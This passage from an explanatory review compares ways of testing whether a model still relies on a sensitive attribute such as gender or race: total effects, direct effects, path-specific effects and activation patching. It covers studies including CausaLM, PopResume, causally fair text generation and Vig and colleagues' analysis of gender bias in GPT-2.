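Here Q is the distribution of answers to the original question, and P is the distribution after the edit. The effect of a concept is the average of D over all its alternative values. For the swap in the nurse example, D is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. D is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so opposite effects can't cancel in the average. However, D doesn't show whom a change favoured.

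Editing many questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, propose other values and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They checked 50 rewritten questions from each of their two datasets and found errors in 6 percent of one sample and 10 percent of the other.

They collected 50 answers to each version of a question, which is too few for a precise estimate. A Bayesian hierarchical model helps by sharing information between questions. For each edit, it fits a regression

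ln[P(y)/P(y₀)] = α + βI

where y₀ is a reference answer and I is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. Each β comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread σ that all concepts in the same category share. If identity has large effects in many questions, σ is large and the model leaves each estimate close to the data. If a category rarely matters, σ is small and the model pulls its estimates towards zero. The mean of zero lets the same concept help candidate A in one question and hurt A in another.

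The pooling makes a strong assumption, though. In the social bias data, the researchers merged 40 categories into three (identity, behaviour and context), so race, gender and wealth share one σ. If one of these strongly affected a model's predictions and the others had no effect, pooling would pull the estimate of the strong effect towards zero.

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's direct effect and how often the explanations cite it. A score of 1 is perfect. The study used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with three models from before 2025. The brackets show 90 percent credible intervals.

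| | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap too much to support a confident ranking. The individual effects are more informative. In one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental status, which had an effect of 0.32. On five social bias questions with a clear factual answer, all three models scored 0.95, which suggests that the method doesn't always find unfaithfulness.

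Some of the large direct effects were not what people usually mean by bias. One question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a white woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and chose the person asking about prices 8 percent of the time. When the researchers removed race and gender, it chose that person 95 percent of the time. Matton and colleagues attribute such changes to safety training, which makes models decline to answer potentially harmful questions, so part of this direct effect is caution. Someone who wants the direct effect of race to be zero would have to object to the caution too, or explain why it doesn't count. But GPT-4o also chose the person asking about prices more often when the researchers made that person a Black man, which is much harder to defend.

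### Training the direct effect away

Two methods from 2020 tried to remove a direct effect as well as measure it. Di Stefano and colleagues, who worked at the credit agency Experian, added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty

where λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the penalty counts. They call a model fair if it does not learn the controlled direct effect of a sensitive attribute Z on the label, given a set of "fair" covariates. These must be relevant to the task, must not directly measure a discriminatory attribute, and must not date from before Z. In lending, income would normally qualify, but the race of the applicant's mother would not.

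Their model never receives Z as an input, so it may seem to have no direct effect to remove. But the labels contain one, and the model can reproduce it through proxies. The penalty detects this with a propensity score b, the probability that a person belongs to group Z = 1 given their covariates. In the simplest version, two regressions describe the labels and the model's current predictions:

label ≈ k + ab + cZ

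prediction ≈ k′ + a′b + c′Z

The direct effect in the labels is c. Among people with score b, a share b belongs to the group, so a model trained without Z effectively replaces cZ with cb. Its slope becomes a′ = a + c, and c′ is about zero. The penalty is c′² + (a′ − a)², where the second term applies only if a′ is larger in magnitude than a. This term pushes the slope back to a, its value without the direct effect.

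They tested this on 100,000 artificial cases with 16 covariates. Two were pure proxies, which depended on Z but had no effect on the label. As λ rose, the weights on the proxies shrank to zero, and the legitimate covariates ended up with about equal weights, as in the equation that generated the data. A penalty that forced both groups to have the same average score led to very different weights. On a census dataset, their penalty lowered the accuracy of a boosted-tree model from about 0.85 to 0.83, and the gap between men and women in positive predictions from 0.10 to 0.06. The artificial test is the stronger evidence, because nobody knows the true direct effect in the census data.

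In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) worked on text, where a concept has no column of its own to penalise. They continued training BERT with two extra tasks. One task predicts the concept under study, such as gender, with reversed gradients that push BERT to make the prediction fail. The other predicts a control concept, such as race, and trains normally so that BERT keeps this information. They then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one, and estimated the concept's effect as the difference between the two classifiers' predictions.

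CausaLM tests its estimates on 33,738 generated sentences about people's moods, swapping names and pronouns so that "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes a sentence about Dan. The table compares the true effects with the estimates from CausaLM and from INLP, a method that removes a concept without protecting any other. The effects are sums of absolute changes in the class probabilities.

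| Concept and its correlation with the label | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, near 0 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, near 0 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, 0.24 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

Protecting a control concept probably explains much of CausaLM's advantage. The altered representation also improved accuracy when gender predicted the mood in the training data. Classifiers using it reached 97.1 percent accuracy on balanced data, compared with 92.4 percent for those using the original BERT.

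Feder and colleagues explain that CausaLM gives a direct effect only if the concept doesn't cause the other concepts. If depression leads a doctor to recommend a treatment, no representation can drop the depression and keep everything about the recommendation, so the estimate mixes direct and indirect effects. The generated sentences were also easy. Gao and Chen (2024) note in *MCCE* that CausaLM was among the methods that can fail on the human-edited restaurant reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) instead describes training a second model to imitate the first model's answers to both original and approximately counterfactual texts.

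Researchers still use the idea of penalising a direct effect. *CausalDisenSeg* (2026), a method for outlining brain tumours when some types of scan are missing, separates features meant to be causal from features meant to carry bias. A small predictor receives only the bias features, and training suppresses its ability to predict the tumour, which makes those features less informative. But if a bias-only predictor succeeds, this shows only that the bias features contain information about the tumour. The main model might not be using that information.

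### The objection from proxies

The main objection is that a model can reach a direct effect of zero by relying on proxies, as the repaired scorer did when it used rugby in place of gender. Every applicant would pass the court's test, but men would still score higher because of their gender.

Defenders of the view can reply that rugby is a concept too, so we should test it. Rugby's direct effect grew with the repair, so testing proxies one by one would have revealed the problem. The owners would also have learned which input to fix, which the total effect doesn't show.

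This works well when there are few proxies and each has a clear effect, but less well when several parts of the input carry the same information. Suppose a scorer adds 0.20 if either the first name or the sports club suggests a man. For an applicant with both cues, changing either one alone leaves the score the same, while changing both lowers it by 0.20. Matton and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with a medical question about anorexia. Removing the statement that the patient was anorexic had almost no effect on the answers, perhaps because the question still described her refusing meals and calling herself fat. They expect replacing a concept to be more reliable than deleting it, and propose changing correlated concepts together in future work.

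Small effects can also add up. If ten hobbies each raise the score by 0.03, and each is 50 percentage points more common among men, gender moves the average score by 10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.15. A tester who ignores individual effects below 0.05 would miss all ten.

A tester also has to think of each proxy. Gao and Chen show mathematically that leaving a concept off the list can bias the estimated effects of the others. In their test on restaurant reviews with BERT, a simple method that uses only the listed concepts had an error of 1.10 with one of the four aspects hidden and 1.29 with two hidden. They reduced these errors to 0.99 and 1.02 by adding "pseudo-concepts", directions in the text's representation that are uncorrelated with everything on the list. But a pseudo-concept has no name, so a tester can't tell whether it stands for gender.

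Even a complete list of covariates would not settle which effects are acceptable. Di Stefano and colleagues decide this before training, by admitting only fair covariates. For an office job they would exclude physical strength, whatever its connection to gender, because it has nothing to do with the work. This rule settles the rugby case, but it doesn't settle what to do with a relevant covariate such as income, which may be lower partly because of past discrimination. Once income is on the list, every effect of gender through income is acceptable under the direct-effect test.

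## The view that permitted and forbidden paths must be separated

On a third view, someone has to decide which paths from a concept to a prediction are permitted and which are forbidden before any measurement can show whether a shortcut is gone. For example, they might allow gender to affect a hiring score through a person's training but not through their first name. A repair has worked if the effect along the forbidden paths is zero, however large the effect along the permitted ones.

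Supporters can argue that the other two tests already involve choosing which paths to permit. Requiring a total effect of zero forbids every path, while requiring a direct effect of zero forbids only the direct one. In hiring, the first test fails even a scorer that judges CVs perfectly, and the second passes a scorer that uses rugby as a proxy for gender.

Sometimes the direct path is the one to permit. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions committee that considers race directly, as part of an affirmative action policy, but wants to block any influence of race that comes from cultural bias in standardised tests. A direct-effect test would fail this policy because of its intended use of race and wouldn't detect any influence through biased test scores.

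### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) introduced two labels for this purpose in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley case, this would be the department an applicant chose. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy, in their sense, is a consequence of the attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the languages spoken at home. This sense is narrower than the usual one because it includes a judgement about what should affect the prediction.

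Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints with opposite defaults. From the skeptic viewpoint, every path is a problem unless a resolving variable lies on it. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. Suppose the owners of a scorer have labelled education as resolving and first names as a proxy, but have not considered rugby. A skeptic would forbid the path through rugby, and a benevolent auditor would allow it. An incomplete list of labels therefore leads to false alarms under the skeptic default and missed discrimination under the benevolent one.

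Statistics can't replace the causal graph or the labels that mark its paths as permitted or forbidden. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome labels and predictions can always detect unresolved discrimination. Two different causal graphs can produce the same distribution, and the best predictor may discriminate in one but not in the other.

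They also show how to remove the influence of a proxy P that affects another feature X. In the linear case, with attribute A, prediction R and noise terms N:

P = α_P A + N_P

X = α_X A + βP + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

If we set the proxy to p by hand, the prediction becomes

R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X)

The proxy has no influence if λ_P = −λ_X β. For example, suppose a male first name raises an interviewer's rating by 0.4 and the scorer weights the rating by 0.5. The name then adds 0.2 to the score through the rating, even if the scorer never receives the name. To cancel this, the scorer has to receive the name and subtract 0.2 for it. The benevolent viewpoint still permits gender to influence the rating in other ways, through the term α_X A.

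The name's total effect on the repaired scorer is zero because two paths cancel by design. The scorer would still fail a direct-effect test, because editing only the name changes the score by 0.2. Paths cancel only while their effects stay equal and opposite, so if the interviewers stop reacting to names, the correction becomes a penalty of 0.2 for men.

### Labelling paths instead of variables

One variable can lie on both a permitted and a forbidden path. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would judge every path separately, but consider this tedious in practice. Path-specific fairness, which Nilforoshan and colleagues trace to work by Nabi and Shpitser (2018), Chiappa (2019) and others, does exactly that. Let Π be the set of forbidden paths and D the decision. The criterion is

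E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

where D(Π, a′) is the decision a person would receive if the attribute were a′ along the paths in Π and unchanged everywhere else. W is the information that defines which people count as similar. If Π contains every path and W contains everything observed, this is counterfactual fairness, so the total-effect view is a special case.

In their admissions example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. Preparation also affects test scores, and the committee sees only race and the score. The committee may accept the influence of race through preparation but not through the direct path from opportunities to the score, which may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. To isolate the forbidden path, we change race and compute the score from the resulting opportunities but the original preparation.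 Labelling each variable as permitted or forbidden couldn't separate the two paths, because educational opportunities lie on both.

Drawing every arrow in a causal graph is often unrealistic, though. With the standard fairness model, which Plečko and Bareinboim use in their work on causal fairness, an auditor only has to sort the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, confounders that it doesn't affect, mediators, and the outcome. The auditor can then divide the mediators into permitted and forbidden ones without knowing how the variables within each group affect one another.

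### Résumés built from population statistics

Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied this approach to language models that score résumés in *PopResume*. They took the division from US employment law, where a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful unless the employer can justify it by the needs of the job. They classify education and years of experience as permitted mediators, under business necessity, and name and address as forbidden ones, under redlining, a term for using neighbourhoods to exclude groups.

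Earlier tests usually inserted a name into an otherwise fixed résumé, which breaks the natural relationship between gender and qualifications. Yu and colleagues instead started from real survey records of employed Americans aged 18 to 44, which included gender, race, age, state and education. They used a second survey to predict years of experience. They drew first names from official records by gender and age, and surnames from census data by race, then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

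This produced 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored the text from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, scored pictures of the résumés with and without a generated portrait photo. These were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and, again, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

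To define the two mediated effects of gender, write S(b, r) for an average score with the direct influence of gender set to "man". Qualifications take the values they would have for gender b, and names and addresses those for gender r, with 1 for men and 0 for women. The effect through qualifications is

BIE = ½{[S(1,1) − S(0,1)] + [S(1,0) − S(0,0)]}

and the effect through name and address is

RIE = ½{[S(1,1) − S(1,0)] + [S(0,1) − S(0,0)]}

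The averaging is necessary because the result can depend on which mediators change first. Suppose S(0,0) is 60, S(1,0) is 64, S(0,1) is 61 and S(1,1) is 67. Men's qualifications add 4 points if the name and address are a woman's and 6 if they are a man's, so BIE is the average, 5. A man's name and address add 1 point to women's qualifications and 3 to men's, so RIE is 2. Their sum is 7, which equals S(1,1) − S(0,0). This is the total indirect effect, although Yu and colleagues call it the natural indirect effect.

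The averaging also involves a judgement about the 2 of the 7 points in this example that appear only when both kinds of mediator change. The formula counts half of them as permitted, but a stricter auditor could count all of them as forbidden, since they would disappear if names and addresses had no influence.

The mixed averages are the hard part, because no applicant has a man's qualifications and a woman's name in the required sense. Yu and colleagues estimate S(1,0) as

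S(1,0) = Σ E[Y | 1, b, r, z] P(b | 1, r, z) P(r | 0, z) P(z)

where Y is the score, b and r now stand for particular qualifications and names or addresses, and z for the confounders, such as age and race. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Predict the score from all the variables, with gender set to "man".
2. Average the prediction over the qualifications of men who have a given name and address.
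3. Average the result over the names and addresses of women with the same confounders, and then over all applicants.

The researchers use a second set of models to predict gender from the other variables, then use the results to reweight the data and correct errors in the first set's predictions. The remaining bias depends on products of the two sets' errors, so it disappears if one model in each pair is accurate. The researchers fit the models on four fifths of the data, apply them to the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth.

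### Five patterns in the scores

Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (gender and race) and four models per format make 120 cases. Yu and colleagues count an effect as present if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. They describe five patterns, which can overlap, and the table gives one case for each. Effects are in points out of 100. Positive numbers favour men, except in the fourth row, where they favour white applicants.

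| Pattern | Frequency | Example | Total | Direct | Name and address | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé doesn't state the attribute | 49 of 80 | Gemini, accountants, gender | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers, gender | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Only qualifications matter | 6 of 120 | Llama-3.1, teachers, gender | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
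| Only name and address matter | 6 of 120 | Gemini, software developers, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | −0.75 | 0.05 |
| Both kinds of mediator matter | 53 of 120 | Llama-3.1, software developers, gender | 1.19 | −0.11 | −1.46 | 2.76 |

The second row is the best argument for separating the paths. GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score after adjustment for age and race. The total effect was −0.034, with an interval from −0.166 to 0.108, so a test of the total effect would not detect a difference. But the direct effect was −0.881, in favour of women, and the indirect effect was 0.847, in favour of men. Within the indirect effect, qualifications favoured men and names and addresses favoured women. If only the path through qualifications is permitted, this scorer fails because gender also affects the score directly and through names and addresses.

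The patterns in which "only" one path matters are less certain than they sound, because an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that an effect is absent. For Llama-3.1 and the teachers, the interval for name and address ran from −0.575 to 0.674, so the forbidden effect could be nearly as large as the permitted one.

Photos had the largest single effect. Among construction labourers, InternVL2-8B showed a direct effect in favour of men of 0.14 points without a photo and 7.36 points with one. Yu and colleagues report that adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. They warn that the image generator may also have varied things they did not control, such as hairstyles and glasses.

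### Is the direct effect really direct?

The 49 cases in the first row are puzzling, because none of those résumés states the applicant's gender or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer the attribute from other entries, such as the name, and use it directly. But if a model infers gender from a name, the effect passes through the name and should count towards the forbidden mediated path, not the direct one.

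The way the researchers built the résumés suggests that the true direct effect is zero in all 80 cases. The rules they describe use education, experience, name, state and age, but not gender or race. If a man and a woman have the same name, age, state, education level and years of experience, their résumés differ only in the schools, employers and job descriptions drawn at random from the same lists, so no scorer could favour one of them on average.

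The most likely explanation is coarse grouping. Estimates become unstable when a variable has many rare values, so the researchers sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, with a threshold of 75 percent. They also sorted the names by typical age, and reduced the states to four regions and seven education levels to three. The estimator adjusts for these groups, but the scorer receives the actual name, state and degree.

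An invented example shows how this can create a direct effect. Suppose the female-typical group contains 10,000 people whose names are 99.5 percent female and 1,000 people whose name is 80 percent female. A scorer gives the first set of people 70 points and the second set 72, based only on their names. Of the 10,750 women in the group, about 7 percent have the less typical name, so women average 70.15. Of the 250 men, 80 percent have it, so men average 71.60. Because the estimator treats all names in the group as equivalent, it reports the 1.45-point difference between men and women as a direct effect, although all of it came through the name.

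Grouping can also misclassify a permitted effect. Associate's and bachelor's degrees fall into the same education group. If men and women hold them in different proportions, and the scorer rates bachelor's degrees higher, part of the effect of education will look like direct discrimination.

In six of the 20 text cases for gender, the direct effect is more than 2 points in either direction, and the indirect effect through name and address has the opposite sign and a similar size. For Mistral and the construction labourers, the direct effect is −2.429 and the indirect effect is 2.428. Estimation error could produce this pattern, because the direct effect is S(0,0) minus the women's average, while the indirect effect is S(1,1) − S(0,0). If the estimate of S(0,0) is 2 points too high, the estimated direct effect rises by 2 and the estimated indirect effect falls by 2, while the total stays the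 same. S(0,0) is also hard to estimate because it relies on the few men with female-typical names.

Some of the reported cancellation between direct and indirect effects may therefore be an artefact, but GPT-4o-mini could still have a forbidden effect that doesn't show in the total. If its whole direct effect of −0.881 really came through names and addresses, their effect would be −0.778 − 0.881 = −1.659, which would nearly cancel the effect of 1.625 through qualifications. The forbidden effect would then be larger than Yu and colleagues reported.

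They suggest building scorers with a known bias along one path and checking whether the method recovers it, which could settle the matter. If a scorer reacts only to names, any direct effect the method reports would be an error. Because auditors have access to the scorer, they could also avoid much of the estimation by changing the name on a résumé and scoring it again.

### Removing only the forbidden paths

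Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, move from measuring effects along paths to removing them. They study text generation, where one output may contain several attributes that influence one another. For example, an analyst asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. The analyst accepts effects of sex that pass through education and wants to remove the rest.

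Allowing education to influence the salary permits two paths, from sex to education to salary and from sex to education to employment to salary. The direct path from sex to salary remains forbidden, and so does the path from sex to employment to salary.

The method fits a model of the population to survey data and adjusts the model to remove the forbidden effects. The adjustment preserves ranks, so a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile for women in her position receives the salary at the 70th percentile for comparable men. The program then draws a complete record from the adjusted population, and the language model writes the story based on that record.

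The researchers tested this with four language models, three US surveys and one artificial population with known effects. When they removed everything, the average gap between groups in the final outcomes fell from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points. The direct part was 0.40 points, the indirect part was 0.20, and the spurious part, which is association through background variables such as age, was 0.07. Because all three parts were small, the small gap was not the result of larger effects cancelling each other.

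The evidence for selective removal is weaker. In the artificial population, with education permitted, removing all the other effects reduced the gap in low salaries from 9.27 to 4.15 points. But when Okanović and colleagues targeted only the indirect effect, it rose from 6.96 to 7.26. They consider this consistent with the permitted paths through education. However, the forbidden path through employment is also part of the indirect effect, and in their equations it works in the same direction, so removing it should have reduced the effect. They acknowledge that they can't tell permitted effects from remaining forbidden ones using their totals.

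The method also doesn't fix the language model. The program chooses the education, job and salary, and the model only has to include them in the stories, which it does accurately. When a separate model extracted these values from the stories, 98.7 to nearly 100 percent matched the ones the program had drawn. Without the program, the model's own tendencies would return.

### What the criterion can cost

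Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that enforcing such criteria can harm the people they are meant to protect. They consider decision-makers who all value graduation and diversity but disagree about how much diversity should count. Under fairly mild assumptions, they prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse for all of these decision-makers than some other policy with the same number of places. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the alternatives led to both more graduates and a more diverse class.

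In their admissions example, the result is extreme: path-specific fairness requires a lottery. The argument starts with the kind of applicant who has the highest chance of admission, x*. Write d(x) for the chance of an applicant with features x. Fairness requires

d(x*) = Σ d(x) × Pr(x* would have had features x in the other group)

The right-hand side is an average of chances, none of which exceeds d(x*), so it can equal d(x*) only if all of those chances do. If x* could have had any test score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have the same chance as x*. Applying the equation to any other applicant gives the same chance, so the committee has to ignore test scores.

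This proof applies only when the criterion requires fairness for every combination of observed features. Versions that require fairness only on average within broader groups do not lead to the lottery, though the result about worse policies usually still applies. The proof also fails if changing race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, because the committee could then set a different threshold for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely.

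Much of the trouble arises because the committee can't observe preparation directly. It sees a test score, which mixes preparation, whose influence is permitted, with coaching and test bias, whose influence isn't. If the committee could observe preparation, then under the same theorem it could admit people on that basis, because changing race along the forbidden path leaves preparation unchanged. The objection is therefore strongest where every useful input mixes permitted and forbidden influences. The objection is also to enforcing the criterion, so someone could accept it and still measure the forbidden effect to find out whether a shortcut remains.

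### Who decides which paths are permitted

None of these methods determines which paths to permit. Yu and colleagues call their division one plausible choice and note that the division may vary between countries and industries. Okanović and colleagues leave the choice to the user and say it requires domain expertise and consideration of the affected groups. Researchers who do choose don't always agree. Education is a permitted mediator in the résumé study, but part of the influence of educational opportunities is forbidden in the admissions example.

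Different theories of justice support different divisions between permitted and forbidden paths. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism, which accepts inequalities that result from people's responsible choices. A stricter form, luck egalitarianism, also limits inequalities that result from brute luck. On such a view, an applicant's choice of department at Berkeley might be a permitted mediator, but access to test coaching would not be. Many mediators involve both choice and luck. For example, whether someone finished a degree may depend on effort as well as on parents' money.

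Prior convictions are another mediator that, like income, may reflect past discrimination. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) examines COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Prior convictions seem relevant to that risk, but a racially biased judge may have treated the same conduct more strictly for some defendants than for others.

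The available data can also restrict the choice. Okanović and colleagues can identify the permitted effects without extra assumptions if the permitted set includes, along with each mediator, every cause of that mediator that the protected attribute affects. An analyst who wants to permit employment but not education therefore has to assume that people keep their ranks when circumstances change. Rho and colleagues avoid assumptions about the form of the equations and calculate a range of values compatible with the data. If the range is wide, it may not show whether a forbidden effect exists.

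The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that disparate-impact liability covers "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office also wrote that employers need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Many more paths would count as permitted under that standard.

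## The view that effects must be traced through the model's components

The total, direct and path-specific tests all compare a model's inputs with its outputs without examining the model's internals. On a fourth view, a shortcut counts as gone only when someone has traced the concept's influence through the network and found that it no longer reaches the prediction.

The argument starts from the fact that a behavioural test covers only the inputs someone tried. Suppose two networks give men and women equal scores on every résumé in a test set. One never computes the applicant's gender. The other infers it from the first name and adds points for men, then subtracts the same points in a later layer that responds to the layout of the test résumés. On a cover letter with a different layout, the later layer doesn't subtract the points, so men score higher. Examining the second network's components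 could reveal this bias, which the test scores would not, and finding the route would also show which other inputs might trigger it.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, offer evidence for this view from three language models released in 2024. They averaged a model's activations over sentences in which a user sounds like an expert and over sentences in which the user sounds like a novice, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's position along it is its expertise score. They then gave the models 2,000 professional questions with an added remark such as "I'm a woman". Demographic remarks shifted the expertise score. Remarks about income also changed the reading level of the answers, but remarks about race and gender barely did.

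The expertise direction can also change hiring decisions. Adding it to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised the share of candidates the model recommended hiring for an IT job from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8 percent. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests are necessary but may not be sufficient.

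Some of this evidence is weak. The researchers report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption of their main figure, so the case for a hidden difference is clearest for income, but the income difference also appeared in the answers. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a direction that can change a decision is not necessarily what the decision normally depends on. The researchers suggest that hidden differences might surface after fine-tuning or under adversarial prompts, but they did not test this.

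Some evidence also suggests that models use the same components in different settings. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares the activity of a model's attention heads with and without prompting. The three most active heads differed by only about 0.12, and the other 1,021 differed negligibly. The paper offers this as a reason bias carries over between the two settings, though similar activity alone doesn't show that these heads cause the bias.

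### Patching one sentence into another

Vig and colleagues founded this approach with a study of gender bias in GPT-2. After one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. They measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by that of the stereotypical one, which here gives 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

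Next they replace "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and the ratio rises to 13.1. They define the total effect as a proportional change because the ratios vary so much between prompts:

TE = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

For a stereotypically male profession such as doctor, the ratio is "she" to "he" and the replacement is "woman".

To find out how much of the effect passes through a particular neuron, researchers run the model on one sentence with the neuron set to its value from the other. To measure the indirect effect, they run the nurse sentence, replace the neuron's value with its value from the man sentence, and let the later layers recompute. To measure the direct effect, they run the man sentence but hold the neuron at its value from the nurse sentence.

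Writing z for the neuron and y for the ratio, the two effects are

NIE = E[y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1]

NDE = E[y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1]

where E averages over the prompts. If overwriting one neuron raised the nurse ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. Researchers now usually call this procedure activation patching. The mediator can also be a group of neurons that the researchers overwrite together.

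For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used different prompts, taken from Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences for testing whether stereotypes affect how a system interprets pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched a head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word when processing the pronoun.

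For the neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to produce 2,873 prompts. The table shows the total effects.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
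| GPT-2 large | 774 | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The effects are almost absent in the untrained network, so they come from training. On Winobias, they mostly grow with model size. On the professions, size makes little difference except in the largest model. Professions that people rated as more strongly gendered tend to have larger effects, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.45 on a logarithmic scale.

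Vig and colleagues left out sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which raises the Winobias and Winogender figures. Without this filter, the Winobias effect falls from 0.12 to 0.01 in the distilled model and from 1.05 to 0.66 in GPT-2 XL. Larger models still tend to have larger effects.

The reported effects are also much larger for stereotypically female professions than for male ones, at 129 and 15 in GPT-2 small. The two columns appear to be swapped, because the average over all professions is 112, close to the female figure, even though the list contains more than four times as many male professions as female ones.

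### A few heads and a few neurons

Most of the effect passes through a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads has as large an effect on Winobias as patching all of them. Vig and colleagues found these heads with a greedy search, which at each step adds the head that raises the effect most. The first six heads it selected are in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One of the strongest heads directs attention from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, and another directs it to the person who doesn't.

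Patching about 4 percent of the neurons is enough to match the effect of patching them all. More than half of these neurons are in the first hidden layer or in the word embeddings, which represent the words before any processing.

Matching the full effect with 10 heads doesn't show that the other components are irrelevant. Many of the other heads and neurons reduce the effect when patched, so the full effect is the net result of increases and reductions. Removing only the 10 heads as a repair would upset the balance between them.

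The locations also depend on the method. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews later studies, most of which find the biased heads and neurons in a model's final layers. One of these, a 2023 study, used a different method on GPT-2 and found that the heads influencing gender bias were in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues found that whether the effect in BERT-large seemed concentrated in a few heads depended on how they calculated the probability of a continuation such as "was caring".

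### When direct and indirect effects add up

In the résumé scorer with gender and rugby, the direct and indirect effects added up to less than the total effect because the two inputs interacted. Vig and colleagues found that for attention heads, the sum was close to the total effect, which is surprising because neural networks contain many interactions.

For the sum to be exact, it is enough that patching changes the ratio by the same amount whichever pronoun the sentence contains:

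y(he) − y(he, z(she)) = y(she, z(he)) − y(she)

The left side is the numerator of the total indirect effect, and the right side is the numerator of the natural indirect effect. If they are equal, there is no interaction remainder. Vig and colleagues compared the two sides, each divided by y(she), for every head and every Winobias sentence. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two sides are therefore roughly equal, with a fair amount of scatter.

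When the researchers patch all the neurons at once, the direct and indirect effects trivially sum to the total effect. The sentences about the nurse and the man differ in one word, which can influence the next prediction only through the neurons at its position. Overwriting all of these neurons turns one run into the other, so the indirect effect equals the total effect, the direct effect is zero, and we learn nothing about how the model works.

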